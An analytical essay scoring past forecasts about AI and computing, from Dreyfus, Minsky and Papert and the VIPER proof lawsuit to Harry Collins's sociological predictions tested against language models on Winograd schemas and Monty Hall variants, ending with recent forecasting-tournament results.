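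The number of possible positions still grew explosively, as Dreyfus described, but computers became fast enough to beat the champion anyway. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. This somewhat supports Dreyfus's view that human players do something else, and it refutes the assumption that a machine has to do the same to win. The best forecast of the date came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was on neither side. In 1990 he extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and expected a computer to beat the best human players by about 2000.

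Dreyfus did better on programs that follow hand-written rules. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on "expert systems", which applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. The systems were useful in narrow fields but coped badly with cases nobody had foreseen, and the market for them shrank at the end of the decade. Rule-based translation and image recognition also improved slowly. The systems that eventually did these tasks well learned from examples, which is how Dreyfus had written that people usually learn such skills. But those systems ran on digital chips, as the image recognition program AlexNet did in 2012, so he was wrong about the kind of machine the tasks required.

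Dreyfus's ranking of tasks by difficulty is probably the most impressive part of his forecast. Computers reached the top level in checkers in 1994, chess in 1997 and image recognition in the 2010s, and fluent translation came later still. They beat the best go players only in 2016, which seems not to fit the ranking, but Dreyfus had written that both chess and go require "global intuition" together with detailed counting out. AlphaGo, the program that won at go, used trained networks to pick out promising moves and a search to examine them.

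He also correctly predicted that a chess player who could hand over the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. Kasparov organised the first prominent match between such players in 1998, and for some years teams of people and computers could beat either alone.

### How researchers gave up on neural networks

Dreyfus thought progress on informal tasks would have to wait for machines more like the brain. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built one candidate, the *perceptron*, a neural network that adjusted the strength of its connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. His Mark 1 machine had 400 light sensors in a square grid, 512 intermediate units with fixed connections to the sensors, and eight output units with adjustable connections.

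In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such a machine could compute. The simplest example of a limit is the function called *exclusive-or*. A unit has two inputs, each on or off, and should respond when exactly one of them is on. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, w₁ and w₂, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t. This imposes four conditions:

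- With both inputs off, the total of zero must not exceed t.
- With only the first on, w₁ must exceed t.
- With only the second on, w₂ must exceed t.
- With both on, w₁ + w₂ must not exceed t.

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no choice of weights will work, however long the machine trains.

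The same difficulty appears when the machine has to tell whether the number of lit points on a grid of sensors is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one intermediate unit would have to be connected to every sensor, which defeated the purpose of a machine meant to combine many small local observations. Telling whether a figure is in one piece was nearly as bad. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, it required units that were each connected to many hundreds of points.

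Their theorems are correct, but they apply to networks with one layer of trainable connections. Adding a unit between input and output lets a network compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input has a weight of 1, the output has a threshold of 0.5, and the extra unit subtracts 2 from the total only when both inputs are on. One active input gives 1, which exceeds the threshold, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which does not. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that researchers knew of this solution by 1961. They lacked a reliable way to train the extra layer.

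Minsky and Papert's actual forecast was about these larger networks. Their "intuitive judgement", for which they offered no proof, was that adding layers would lead nowhere. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, forecast the opposite in a 1970 review. He wrote that networks with more layers might be capable of rich behaviour once somebody had developed the mathematics to analyse them. Block was right, though he gave no date. In 1986 back-propagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error, became widely known and made it practical to train several layers.

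Olazaran found that most of the people who could have answered Minsky and Papert had moved on to other work before their book appeared, which helps explain why the field sided with them for almost twenty years. Bernard Widrow at Stanford was applying his methods to telephone systems and antennas, where they worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to a robot programmed with symbols and rules. One of the group's leaders recalled that it took up to two years to win over the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly because some people there disliked perceptrons.

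Rosenblatt continued with little support. The Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, could typically offer $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions and had chosen rule-based AI. He died in a boating accident in 1971. In a 1996 article, Olazaran concludes that people came to accept *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end because rule-based AI became an established field with its own money and authority.

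Olazaran argues persuasively that the theorem alone cannot explain the decision, since it did not cover the networks that mattered. His claim that technical superiority results from the end of a controversy, and so cannot help cause it, is less persuasive, because Widrow and the Stanford group had tried for years to train more layers and had failed. It is also unclear whether money would have saved the field. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Another official there, Marvin Denicoff, said that large sums do not always make the difference. The success of AlexNet, which needed chips that nobody could have bought in 1970, suggests they were partly right.

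Sociologists get no credit here, because a forecast must precede the outcome and Olazaran wrote after the revival. His history is still useful to forecasters. If nobody is working on a method, its lack of progress is weak evidence that it cannot work. In 1975, a count of papers or benchmark results would have shown neural networks making little progress, partly because so few people were being paid to work on them.

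### Can anyone trust a proof that nobody reads?

In the 1970s some computer scientists wanted to replace software testing with mathematical proof, because tests can cover only a few of the situations a program may encounter, while a proof would cover all of them. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that the project would fail. They were computer scientists too, but as MacKenzie explains, their argument was about how mathematicians behave.

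"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a mathematician with a new proof running into the hall to find someone who will listen. Colleagues look for mistakes, simplify the argument and use the theorem in their own work, and they gradually come to trust it. The paper argues that a proof that a program is correct can't earn trust this way. It is a very long chain of tiny steps that nobody wants to read or hear about, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all.

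One opponent replied that the truth of a theorem is not a matter for "a general election". Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, compared the paper to a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. But he agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs are unconvincing. He wanted programmers to write short, elegant proofs that a person could understand.

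For more than two decades the forecast looked accurate. American Scientist (2002) reported that people seldom tried to prove large programs correct, and that most software engineers still relied on testing and patching. To show why proofs were so laborious, it gave the example of the instruction x = y + 1, which appears to change only x. If both names refer to the same place in memory, the instruction also changes y, and a proof has to rule out every such case.

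Chipmakers had a stronger reason to persist, because they cannot easily patch a chip after selling it. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor occasionally divided wrongly, and Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. Its competitor AMD soon had a machine-checked proof of the division procedure in one of AMD's processors, and Intel later replaced some of its testing with proof.

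In 2009 researchers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, the central part of an operating system. The program had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the proof had about 200,000, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. In 2014 other researchers introduced CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs into machine code without changing what they do. By 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the tedium that had made such proofs unattractive.

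De Millo, Lipton and Perlis assumed that people must read a proof before they can reasonably trust it. Hardly anyone who uses seL4 has read its 200,000 lines of proof. Users trust a proof checker, a fairly small program that tests every step against fixed rules. Specialists have examined the checker closely and used it for many other proofs, so it has gained their confidence much as De Millo and his colleagues said theorems do. People must also read the statement of what has been proved, since a flawless proof that a program meets the wrong specification is useless. De Millo and his colleagues were right that trust depends on a community, but they overlooked that the community could examine something much shorter than the proof.

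The 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did much better as a forecast of ordinary practice. In 2000, most programmers still tested their software and did not prove it correct, so the paper was a better guide to what companies would do than its opponents' arguments were.

### The lawsuit over the VIPER chip

In 1987 three STS scholars, Eloína Peláez, James Fleck and Donald MacKenzie, considered what would happen when customers started to pay for such proofs. British government advisers had recommended in 1986 that proof should eventually be compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. The advisers wrote as though everyone agreed on what a proof is. The three scholars knew that standards of proof change, and that nineteenth-century mathematicians had rejected arguments that satisfied their predecessors. They expected similar disagreements about computer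 proofs, with money at stake.

The test was VIPER, which *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes as the first microprocessor on the market for which someone claimed a proof of correct design. John Cullyer and two colleagues at a Ministry of Defence laboratory designed it for uses where a mistake could kill. The methods of the 1980s could not directly prove that the circuits met the specification, so the team described the chip at four levels of detail and tried to connect each level to the next.

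| Connection | What supported it by 1989 |
|---|---|
| From the specification of each instruction to the steps the chip goes through in carrying it out | A machine-checked proof |
| From those steps to a diagram of the chip's main components | An unfinished proof |
| From the diagram to the individual logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checks |

Avra Cohn at Cambridge produced the machine-checked proof, which took six months and more than a million steps because machine checking requires every inference to be spelled out. Cullyer's proof on paper had taken three weeks. Cohn then completed over seven million steps of a proof that the component diagram met the specification, but decided in May 1988 that finishing it would take too much more work.

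By then newspapers and magazines were calling VIPER mathematically free of design faults. MacKenzie reports that Cohn worried this could create a false sense of security. Even a complete proof would only relate one written description of the chip to another. It could not show that the specification matched what the designers wanted, or that the factory had built the chip to the drawings.

NASA commissioned a separate assessment from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who worked for a company in Texas. They accepted only Cohn's finished proof as formal. The laboratory's simulations did not qualify, for example, because they depended on translating the design from one computer language into another, and nobody had proved the translation correct. Nobody had found a fault in the chip, but Brock and Hunt concluded that the team's intensive simulation and informal checking of VIPER did not amount to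 formal verification. Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of their draft.

Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had bought the rights to sell VIPER's software tools and a system for building prototypes. In January 1991 it took the Ministry to the High Court, claiming among other complaints that the Ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling the design proved. The Ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge had to decide whether the chain of reasoning was a proof. After the case ended, Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, argued that if only fully formal arguments count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven. The Ministry could have used this argument in its defence.

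Whether the prediction came true depends on the version. In the 1987 text, as MacKenzie quotes it, the three scholars wrote only that judges might soon have to settle "what constitutes a mathematical proof procedure". Elsewhere in the same book, he writes that they had predicted that demand for such proofs would "inevitably lead to a court ruling". In the introduction, he calls the prediction "broadly successful" but describes it as a prediction of eventual litigation. A suit followed within four years but did not lead to a ruling, so the 1987 version was nearly right. The scholars had correctly predicted the kind of dispute and its cause.

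No ruling on the question has become well known since, although an unreported case or a private settlement would be easy to miss. MacKenzie predicted in 1993 that VIPER would not remain the only case. He also expected disputes to move on to the rules of logic inside formal proofs, such as the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Some mathematicians refuse to use this law for infinite collections. He thought that commercial interests would "inevitably" carry such questions into court, but they do not seem to have done so.

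Part of the reason may be that customers began to define their terms. In April 1991 the Ministry published a standard for safety-critical software that distinguished a "formal proof", in which every step follows by explicit rules, from a "rigorous argument" of the kind mathematicians publish in journals. If a contract states which one the buyer is paying for, a court has much less to decide. This fits the sociologists' view that people negotiate what counts as proof, though their main mistake was expecting the negotiation to take place in court.

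### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a chess champion and an important theorem within ten years | Timing | Both happened after nearly forty years |
| Dreyfus, 1965: rule-based programs will stall on language and perception | Limits of a method | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965: no digital computer will master such tasks | Limits of a method | Wrong |
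| Minsky and Papert, 1969: more layers will not rescue neural networks | Limits of a method | Wrong |
| Block, 1970: more layers will be useful once the mathematics exists | Limits of a method, conditional | Right, but with no date |
| De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979: proofs of programs cannot earn trust | Limits of a method | Wrong, though they stayed rare for decades |
| Peláez, Fleck and MacKenzie, 1987: a court will have to decide what a proof is | Conflict over a technology | Near hit, with a lawsuit but no ruling |
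| MacKenzie, 1993: courts will have to consider rules of logic | Conflict over a technology | No known case |

The claims about limits were most accurate when they concerned a particular way of building programs. They failed when forecasters extended them to all digital computers, neural networks or machine-checked proofs, because somebody later found a method the forecasters had not considered. Minsky and Papert, AI researchers themselves, made this mistake too, so it was not limited to outsiders.

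Simon's dates were less accurate than the assumption that nothing would change, which would have been correct for both chess and theorems in 1967. Dreyfus deserves credit for predicting which tasks computers would master first, but little for doubting Simon's dates, since anyone who always expects failure would have done equally well.

Both predictions about courts came from asking what would happen when people with money at stake disagreed about what counts as a proof. A forecaster could not have made either one by studying chips or proof checkers.

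### How hindsight affects the choice of cases

These cases are not a random sample. People still quote Simon because his predicted dates were so wrong, and they remember Dreyfus partly for his tone, which *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's artificial alchemy* calls "famously combative". A cautious researcher who predicted in 1957 that computers would play somewhat better chess by 1967 would have been right but forgotten.

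The VIPER prediction comes from a paper read at a workshop in Manchester, and it is known today mainly because MacKenzie reported it after it had nearly come true. If Charter had never sued, MacKenzie would have had little reason to mention it. If a group of scholars makes twenty independent predictions, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and readers who hear only about the success will think too highly of the method. Nobody kept a list of the predictions MacKenzie and his colleagues made, though there is no sign that they made that many.

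Who looks right also depends on the year of the assessment. In 1985 Simon's predictions about chess and theorems had failed, neural networks still looked like a dead end, and almost no large programs had complete proofs, so the sceptics appeared to have been right on every question. By 2010 a computer had beaten the world chess champion and the seL4 kernel had been proved correct, but a fair judge could still have sided with Dreyfus on language and vision, a judgement that would have needed revising within a few years.

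Forecasts that something cannot be done are especially exposed to this effect, because they can look correct for decades and then suddenly fail. A forecast with a deadline, like Simon's, can be scored at its deadline. For the others, it would have been fairest to agree on a scoring date at the start. Dreyfus came close in 1965, when he proposed that AI researchers meet in November 1967 to compare Simon's predictions with the results, but he set no date for scoring his own.

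## What did the sociology of knowledge predict about language models?

For more than thirty years, Harry Collins, a sociologist long based at Cardiff University, has published claims about what computers cannot do. Many are specific enough to test, which is unusual in STS. The claims follow from a theory of knowledge he developed largely during 45 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. Collins holds that knowledge belongs to social groups, and that people acquire it through *socialisation*, which means living or working among a group's members until they judge things much as the others do. He therefore expected machines outside society to fail wherever people have to bend a rule sensibly.

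Language models are a hard case for this theory because they have never lived in a society, but developers have trained them on an enormous amount of writing by people who have.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate tacit knowledge with the TEA laser, an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram tended to put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful team copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but a builder could copy the habit without knowing why it helped.

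Physicists later wrote the reason down, so a machine could now learn it from a book. Collins thinks knowing how to apply social rules is different. *The New Orthodoxy*, a paper he wrote for a 2008 book, uses the example of taking wine to a dinner party but buying it in a restaurant. A programmer can give a computer both rules, but the computer then needs another rule to tell which situation it is in, and a further rule for applying that one. People escape this regress because they have grown up among others who go to dinner parties and restaurants.

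Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided human actions into two kinds in their 1998 book, *The Shape of Actions*. Anyone can copy a *mimeomorphic* action by repeating the same visible behaviour, such as pressing the keys for a telephone number. To copy a *polimorphic* action, such as greeting someone, a person has to vary the behaviour to suit the social setting. Collins writes that if he greeted his partner with "you bastard" after a long absence, she would probably hear affection, but almost anyone else would not.

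Riding a bicycle involves both kinds. Few riders can explain how they balance, but engineers have built machines that can balance on a bicycle. Riding in traffic also requires understanding local conventions, which differ between China and America, and Collins thought no foreseeable machine could do that. *Ways of going on*, an article about medical skill, goes further and claims that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions at all.

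The difference between "cannot" and "no foreseeable way" matters when scoring Collins's predictions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through traffic in several American cities. Their makers map and test each city first, which fits Collins's point that conventions are local, but the cars do cope with other drivers, which counts against the stronger claim, "cannot". The weaker claim was about what anybody could foresee in 2008, and it gave forecasters little idea of how long the obstacle would last.

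Collins also had an explanation for machines that seem to know more than they do. *Artificial experts* (Collins, 1990) argued that machines are limited because people cannot put into symbols what every community knows. For example, if someone 69 inches tall uses a pocket calculator to multiply by 2.54 and get their height in centimetres, it shows 175.26. Height isn't constant to that precision from one breath to the next, so the person reads the answer as 175 without noticing the correction. Collins calls this *repair*, and he thinks people do so much of it that they credit the machine with their own understanding.

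### The trophy and the suitcase

Collins's 2018 book, *Artifictional Intelligence*, applied the theory to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins 2021) restates the book's scale of six levels of AI. At the second level, where Collins placed the programs of the time, a machine does a job that a person used to do, but people have to repair its output. At the third, the machine can also repair people's errors, for instance by using context to work out what a muddled sentence means. A machine would show it had reached the third level by passing a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges question a hidden machine and a hidden person at length and try to tell which is which.

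In *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) reports that Collins's book considers deep learning fundamentally incapable of mastering human language. Richards quotes Collins in the interview *Artifictional intelligence* as saying that AI won't reach the third level "by the current means". This is a proper forecast because it specifies a method and a test. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, complained that the book contained little about actual AI techniques, but he thought its argument about language was probably correct. In 2020, then, the view was not just a sociologist's prejudice.

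Collins's favourite quick test was a sentence saying that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too small. People understand that "it" is the suitcase, and that "it" would be the trophy if the last word were "big". A French translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, because the word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. Google Translate used the masculine both times. Such pairs are called *Winograd schemas*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The researchers who turned them into a formal test in 2011 wanted questions that people could answer easily but that no program could answer by counting which words usually occur together.

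When the book came out, machines did very badly on Winograd schemas. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016) reports that the best entrant in a 2016 contest answered 58.3 per cent of a set of related pronoun questions correctly. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original schemas scored 57.1 per cent in 2018, and a language model called RoBERTa scored 90.1 per cent a year later. Researchers then built a larger and harder test, WinoGrande, and removed many questions that a program could answer from superficial clues.

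Each question has two possible answers, so a system that only guesses will get about half right. The last column below corrects for this by assuming that a system answered some questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest.

| System | Test | Score | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system to beat chance, 2018 | Original schemas | 57.1% | 14% |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | Original schemas | 90.1% | 80% |
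| RoBERTa, 2019 | WinoGrande | 79.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | WinoGrande | 87.5% | 75% |
| People | WinoGrande | 94% | 88% |

A forecaster who looked only at the scores up to 2018 would also have missed the jump. But Collins's theory of why machines failed gave him a reason to expect them to keep failing.

Collins conceded the 90 per cent score in notes and a postscript to the 2021 paper, but argued that machines still failed at plenty of similar problems, that the success seemed to come from ad hoc fixes, and that people normally score close to 100 per cent, which he called a difference in quality, not quantity. The last point looks weak because people score 94 per cent on WinoGrande. His doubts about the test had better support. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), by researchers in the field, also concluded that the successful systems had not demonstrated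 common sense.

Later work partly supports him. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came at the end. The meaning stayed the same, but every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since moving the gap also changed which words the researchers used to calculate a model's preference. They tested fairly old models whose weights are public, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

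### What Collins changed his mind about

Collins had always said that a machine would need socialisation, but he did not think it would need much of a body. He based this on experiments in which judges tried to tell members of a group from outsiders by their answers to questions. Colour-blind people can pass as people with normal colour vision because they have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when physicists in the field questioned him. If people can learn this much from talk alone, a machine immersed in language might learn a great deal too. Dreyfus had less reason to expect this because he stressed the role of the body.

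In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepted that language models were undergoing "something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier programs had. Language models take up a society's language as it changes, whereas programmers had to update hand-written rules. Collins had seen the beginnings of this in 2021, when he called the racism and sexism that programs picked up from the internet a triumph for deep learning, because they showed that a machine could absorb a society's attitudes.

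The revised theory attributes the problem to the order in which a model learns. A child learns first in a family, where a few trusted people call the same object by the same name every time. Collins speculates that this is where children get their basic idea of truth. A language model starts instead with written text, most of it by strangers who contradict one another. He thinks this is why ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not exist as far as he could tell, two had titles altered from other people's books, and another had mistakes in its title and date.

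An anonymous referee called the paper outdated because a newer version of ChatGPT had not made the same mistakes about Collins's books. Collins answered that a fix would be interesting if somebody could explain how it worked. He thinks it is useful for critics to say that engineers will "never" do one thing without first doing another, because everyone learns something if the critics are proved wrong. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know how confident Collins is in each "never".

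The 2024 paper also makes a forecast that has been fairly accurate. Collins expected computers to threaten to surpass people in branches of science such as molecular biology and chemistry, where researchers try huge numbers of variations on procedures that everyone accepts.

### How physicists recognise a fringe paper

Collins and Thorne applied the argument to frontier research. Collins had sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One respondent remarked that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of them thought it worth following up. They had never heard of the author, who had achieved little else in science, or of the journal, whose authors mostly cited one another. The style was slightly off, and the paper looked like another attack on relativity of a kind physicists no longer took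 seriously.

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to judge which new ideas deserve attention mainly by talking to each other in small groups that control who may join. Language models do not take part in those conversations, and the conclusions reach print only after the uncertain stage is over. A model should therefore be good at settled science and poor at judging which new ideas deserve attention.

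Collins and Thorne admit that a model might come across similar criteria in written sources, which is a bigger concession than they suggest. A model with access to a library database could look up the author's record, the journal's standing and the pattern of citations, which covers most of the reasons the physicists gave. The hard part is weighing them, since the same checks would also count against an unknown author with a brilliant idea. A fair trial would mix fringe papers with sound papers by equally obscure authors and compare the models' choices with the physicists'. Collins and Thorne describe only the physicists' side of that comparison.

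### Twenty models and a goat

They ran an experiment on a puzzle called the *Monty Hall problem*. A game show has a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should accept, because door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves door B with a two-in-three chance.

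In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind them. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

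To test this, they needed a variant of the puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about a game played by the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching to win the car. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. They put the same question to people after explaining the original puzzle, and received 14 answers. They rejected four, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original solution. The other ten all suggested that the goat might be worth more than the car. A contestant who wants the goat should stay with door A, which hides one two times out of three. One person chose door C, which had already been opened to show a goat.

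Rejecting four of the human answers biases the comparison somewhat, since one was a bare "yes", the same advice the models gave. But even if all four people had overlooked the goat's value, 10 of the 14 would still have noticed it, compared with none of the 20 models. The models were not 20 independent cases, since OpenAI had made six of them and Google four. Their training may also have mattered, because it included many exam questions with irrelevant details, whereas a person who hears about an apocalypse assumes that the speaker mentioned it for a reason. That would explain the result without contradicting it, because guessing why somebody mentioned something is the kind of social skill Collins has in mind.

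Collins and Thorne also describe *overshadowing*, their name for failures that arise when an answer is too well known. When told that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, GPT-4o gave a 50 per cent chance of finding it alive. In Schrödinger's famous thought experiment, the cat starts out alive. GPT-4o also planned several crossings for a farmer who only had to row one goat across a river. The warning is useful because it helps locate mistakes in new problems that closely resemble famous ones.

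### Could any success count against the theory?

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse puzzle differently "in a year or two" if their paper was published and discussed. They published it in April 2026, so the forecast is not yet due. It is more specific than most predictions in STS because it has a rough date and a clear subject. But even if it comes true, it won't show that their explanation is right, because anyone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same thing.

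Collins and Thorne have two ways to explain any success after the fact. Either people had written about the problem, or a developer had put the answer in by hand. Both happen, but outsiders can rarely check because companies keep their training data secret. One of their examples fits neither explanation well. Collins kept the doors opaque but let the goats defecate on their way to the boxes, leaving a trail for the contestant to follow. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and Collins and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

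Collins and Thorne's strongest claim is that models fail whenever they are asked a new kind of question that is not in the written record. Elsewhere they say only that some apparent improvements depend mainly on new human text, and that better designs and training also help. Hardly anyone would deny this weaker claim, but the stronger one could be proved false and should be fairly easy to test.

Suppose researchers wrote 50 new twists on old puzzles and kept them offline. If models from 2023 solved 10 and models from 2026 solved 40, discussion of the puzzles could not explain the difference, because they had never been published. If each generation solved about 10 at first sight and improved only after publication, that would strongly support Collins and Thorne. Researchers could also give the apocalypse puzzle to a model whose training text was collected before anyone had read about it.

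The closest existing evidence comes from the Winograd questions. Gevers and colleagues searched training data for the questions, and compared questions that models had probably been trained on with others they probably had not. Memorisation made very little difference to the scores. This rules out the simplest explanation, that models repeat answers from their training data. Collins could still reply that people have written a great deal about whether objects fit into other objects, and that this text is all a model needs to answer the questions.

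Collins and Thorne have started a test that could distinguish the theories. In April 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model's answer was no. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had just promised a huge research effort on the causes of autism. Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking the question to see whether many new publications, or political pressure on developers, will change the answers. If the answers changed to yes while the evidence remained the same, that would support the view that models' answers follow what people write.

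### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Nobody could prove it until November 2026, when a proof produced with AI arrived.

Collins and Thorne had written earlier in the year that language models matched a PhD student at searching the literature but not at original thought. This proof wasn't in the literature, so no search could have found it. Unwritten talk among experts could not have supplied it either, because a mathematician who had heard a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have made it public. But such talk may include a sense of which approaches are promising, and the people involved could have passed that on to the AI.

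Collins's best reply comes from the same paper. He and Thorne describe *hypernormal* science, in which researchers agree so completely on procedures and assumptions that they make progress by solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines that master games with fixed rules should not contribute at the frontier of such a field. Mathematics fits part of this description. Its rules of inference are explicit and a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can test an idea without relying on a community's judgment.

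The rest of the description fits badly. In a hypernormal science, progress depends only on time and resources, not creativity. Few mathematicians before November 2026 would have said that proving the Riemann hypothesis required only time and resources. Collins and Thorne's example is molecular biology. If others add mathematics after a machine succeeds there, the category can be made to fit any result and so can't be used to predict one. Calling mathematics hypernormal would also be an odd retreat for sociologists of knowledge, who had used the VIPER affair to show that people disagree about what a proof is.

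The idea would be more useful as a forecast. Somebody could rank research fields by how much their experts agree on methods and how quickly results can be checked, then predict that AI will make original contributions in that order. High-energy physics would probably rank well above the study of pandemic lockdowns, where Collins and Thorne find it very hard to see how computers could contribute at all.

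### Whose discovery was the enzyme?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team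 cannot see them.

Whether the case counts against Collins depends on which account is right. If the agents found the system in public databases without much guidance, they reached a result at the frontier without hearing the experts' private talk. That would count against the claim that models need such talk, although Collins expected machines to do well in molecular biology. If Anthropic's staff steered the agents towards the right place, people judged what was worth looking for, as Collins would expect. Outsiders could help to settle the question if Anthropic let them examine the prompts and logs of the search.

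The dispute also casts doubt on a premise that both accounts share. Collins and Thorne wrote that models are not invited into the forums where scientists discuss unfinished work, but the Copenhagen researchers evidently discussed unfinished work with a model. Even if none of it reached the agents, scientists now routinely type into chatbots things they would once have told only a colleague. A company that trained on those conversations, with permission, would have a written record of the early stage of research, which Collins says has none. A forecast based on the information models cannot access should therefore depend on companies' data policies and scientists' habits, both of which can change within a year.

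As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Biologists still have to find out and decide whether it matters, which they will do through the slow process of argument that Collins has described for most of his career.

### Knowing like a person and doing the job

In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins distinguished between three things engineers may want: a useful machine, one that works as people do, or one that produces the same results by any means. He compared this to pulling. Someone can learn a lot about pulling by studying a farm tractor, but they will learn nothing about muscles because it runs on a diesel engine.

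His claim that language models learn differently from people is well supported. They have no childhood and no colleagues, and they learn mostly from text that people wrote. But to conclude that this limits what they can do, he must also assume that only somebody brought up in a society can perform the task in question. That assumption proved false for Winograd schemas, and it would be hard to defend for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Machines solved the schemas by a method he had not considered, much as chess programs had succeeded by methods Dreyfus had not considered.

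How a machine learned still affects the kind of mistakes it makes. A person who can explain Schrödinger's thought experiment will not expect a dead cat to revive, but GPT-4o could explain the experiment and still make that mistake. An employer who assumes that a model that answers fluently also has a fluent person's common sense may be unpleasantly surprised. Collins calls such convincing performances dangerous as long as the machine can still make an occasional devastating mistake, because people find its answers increasingly hard to resist.

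Collins wrote in 2021 that he would be "delighted" if a machine passed a properly demanding Turing test, and would then accept that engineers had simulated human intelligence. His third level does not require a machine to work the way a person does, so it would not matter whether the machine had grown up in a family or learned everything from text.

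## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Collins wrote about what machines would fail to do, but he seldom gave a date or said how sure he was. Since 2022 several organisations have asked forecasters for dates and probabilities, then published the answers beside the results. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2025, though, progress was slower than some of the people with the fastest forecasts had predicted.

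### The tournament of 2022

In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records of predicting events. The organisers asked 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

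| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

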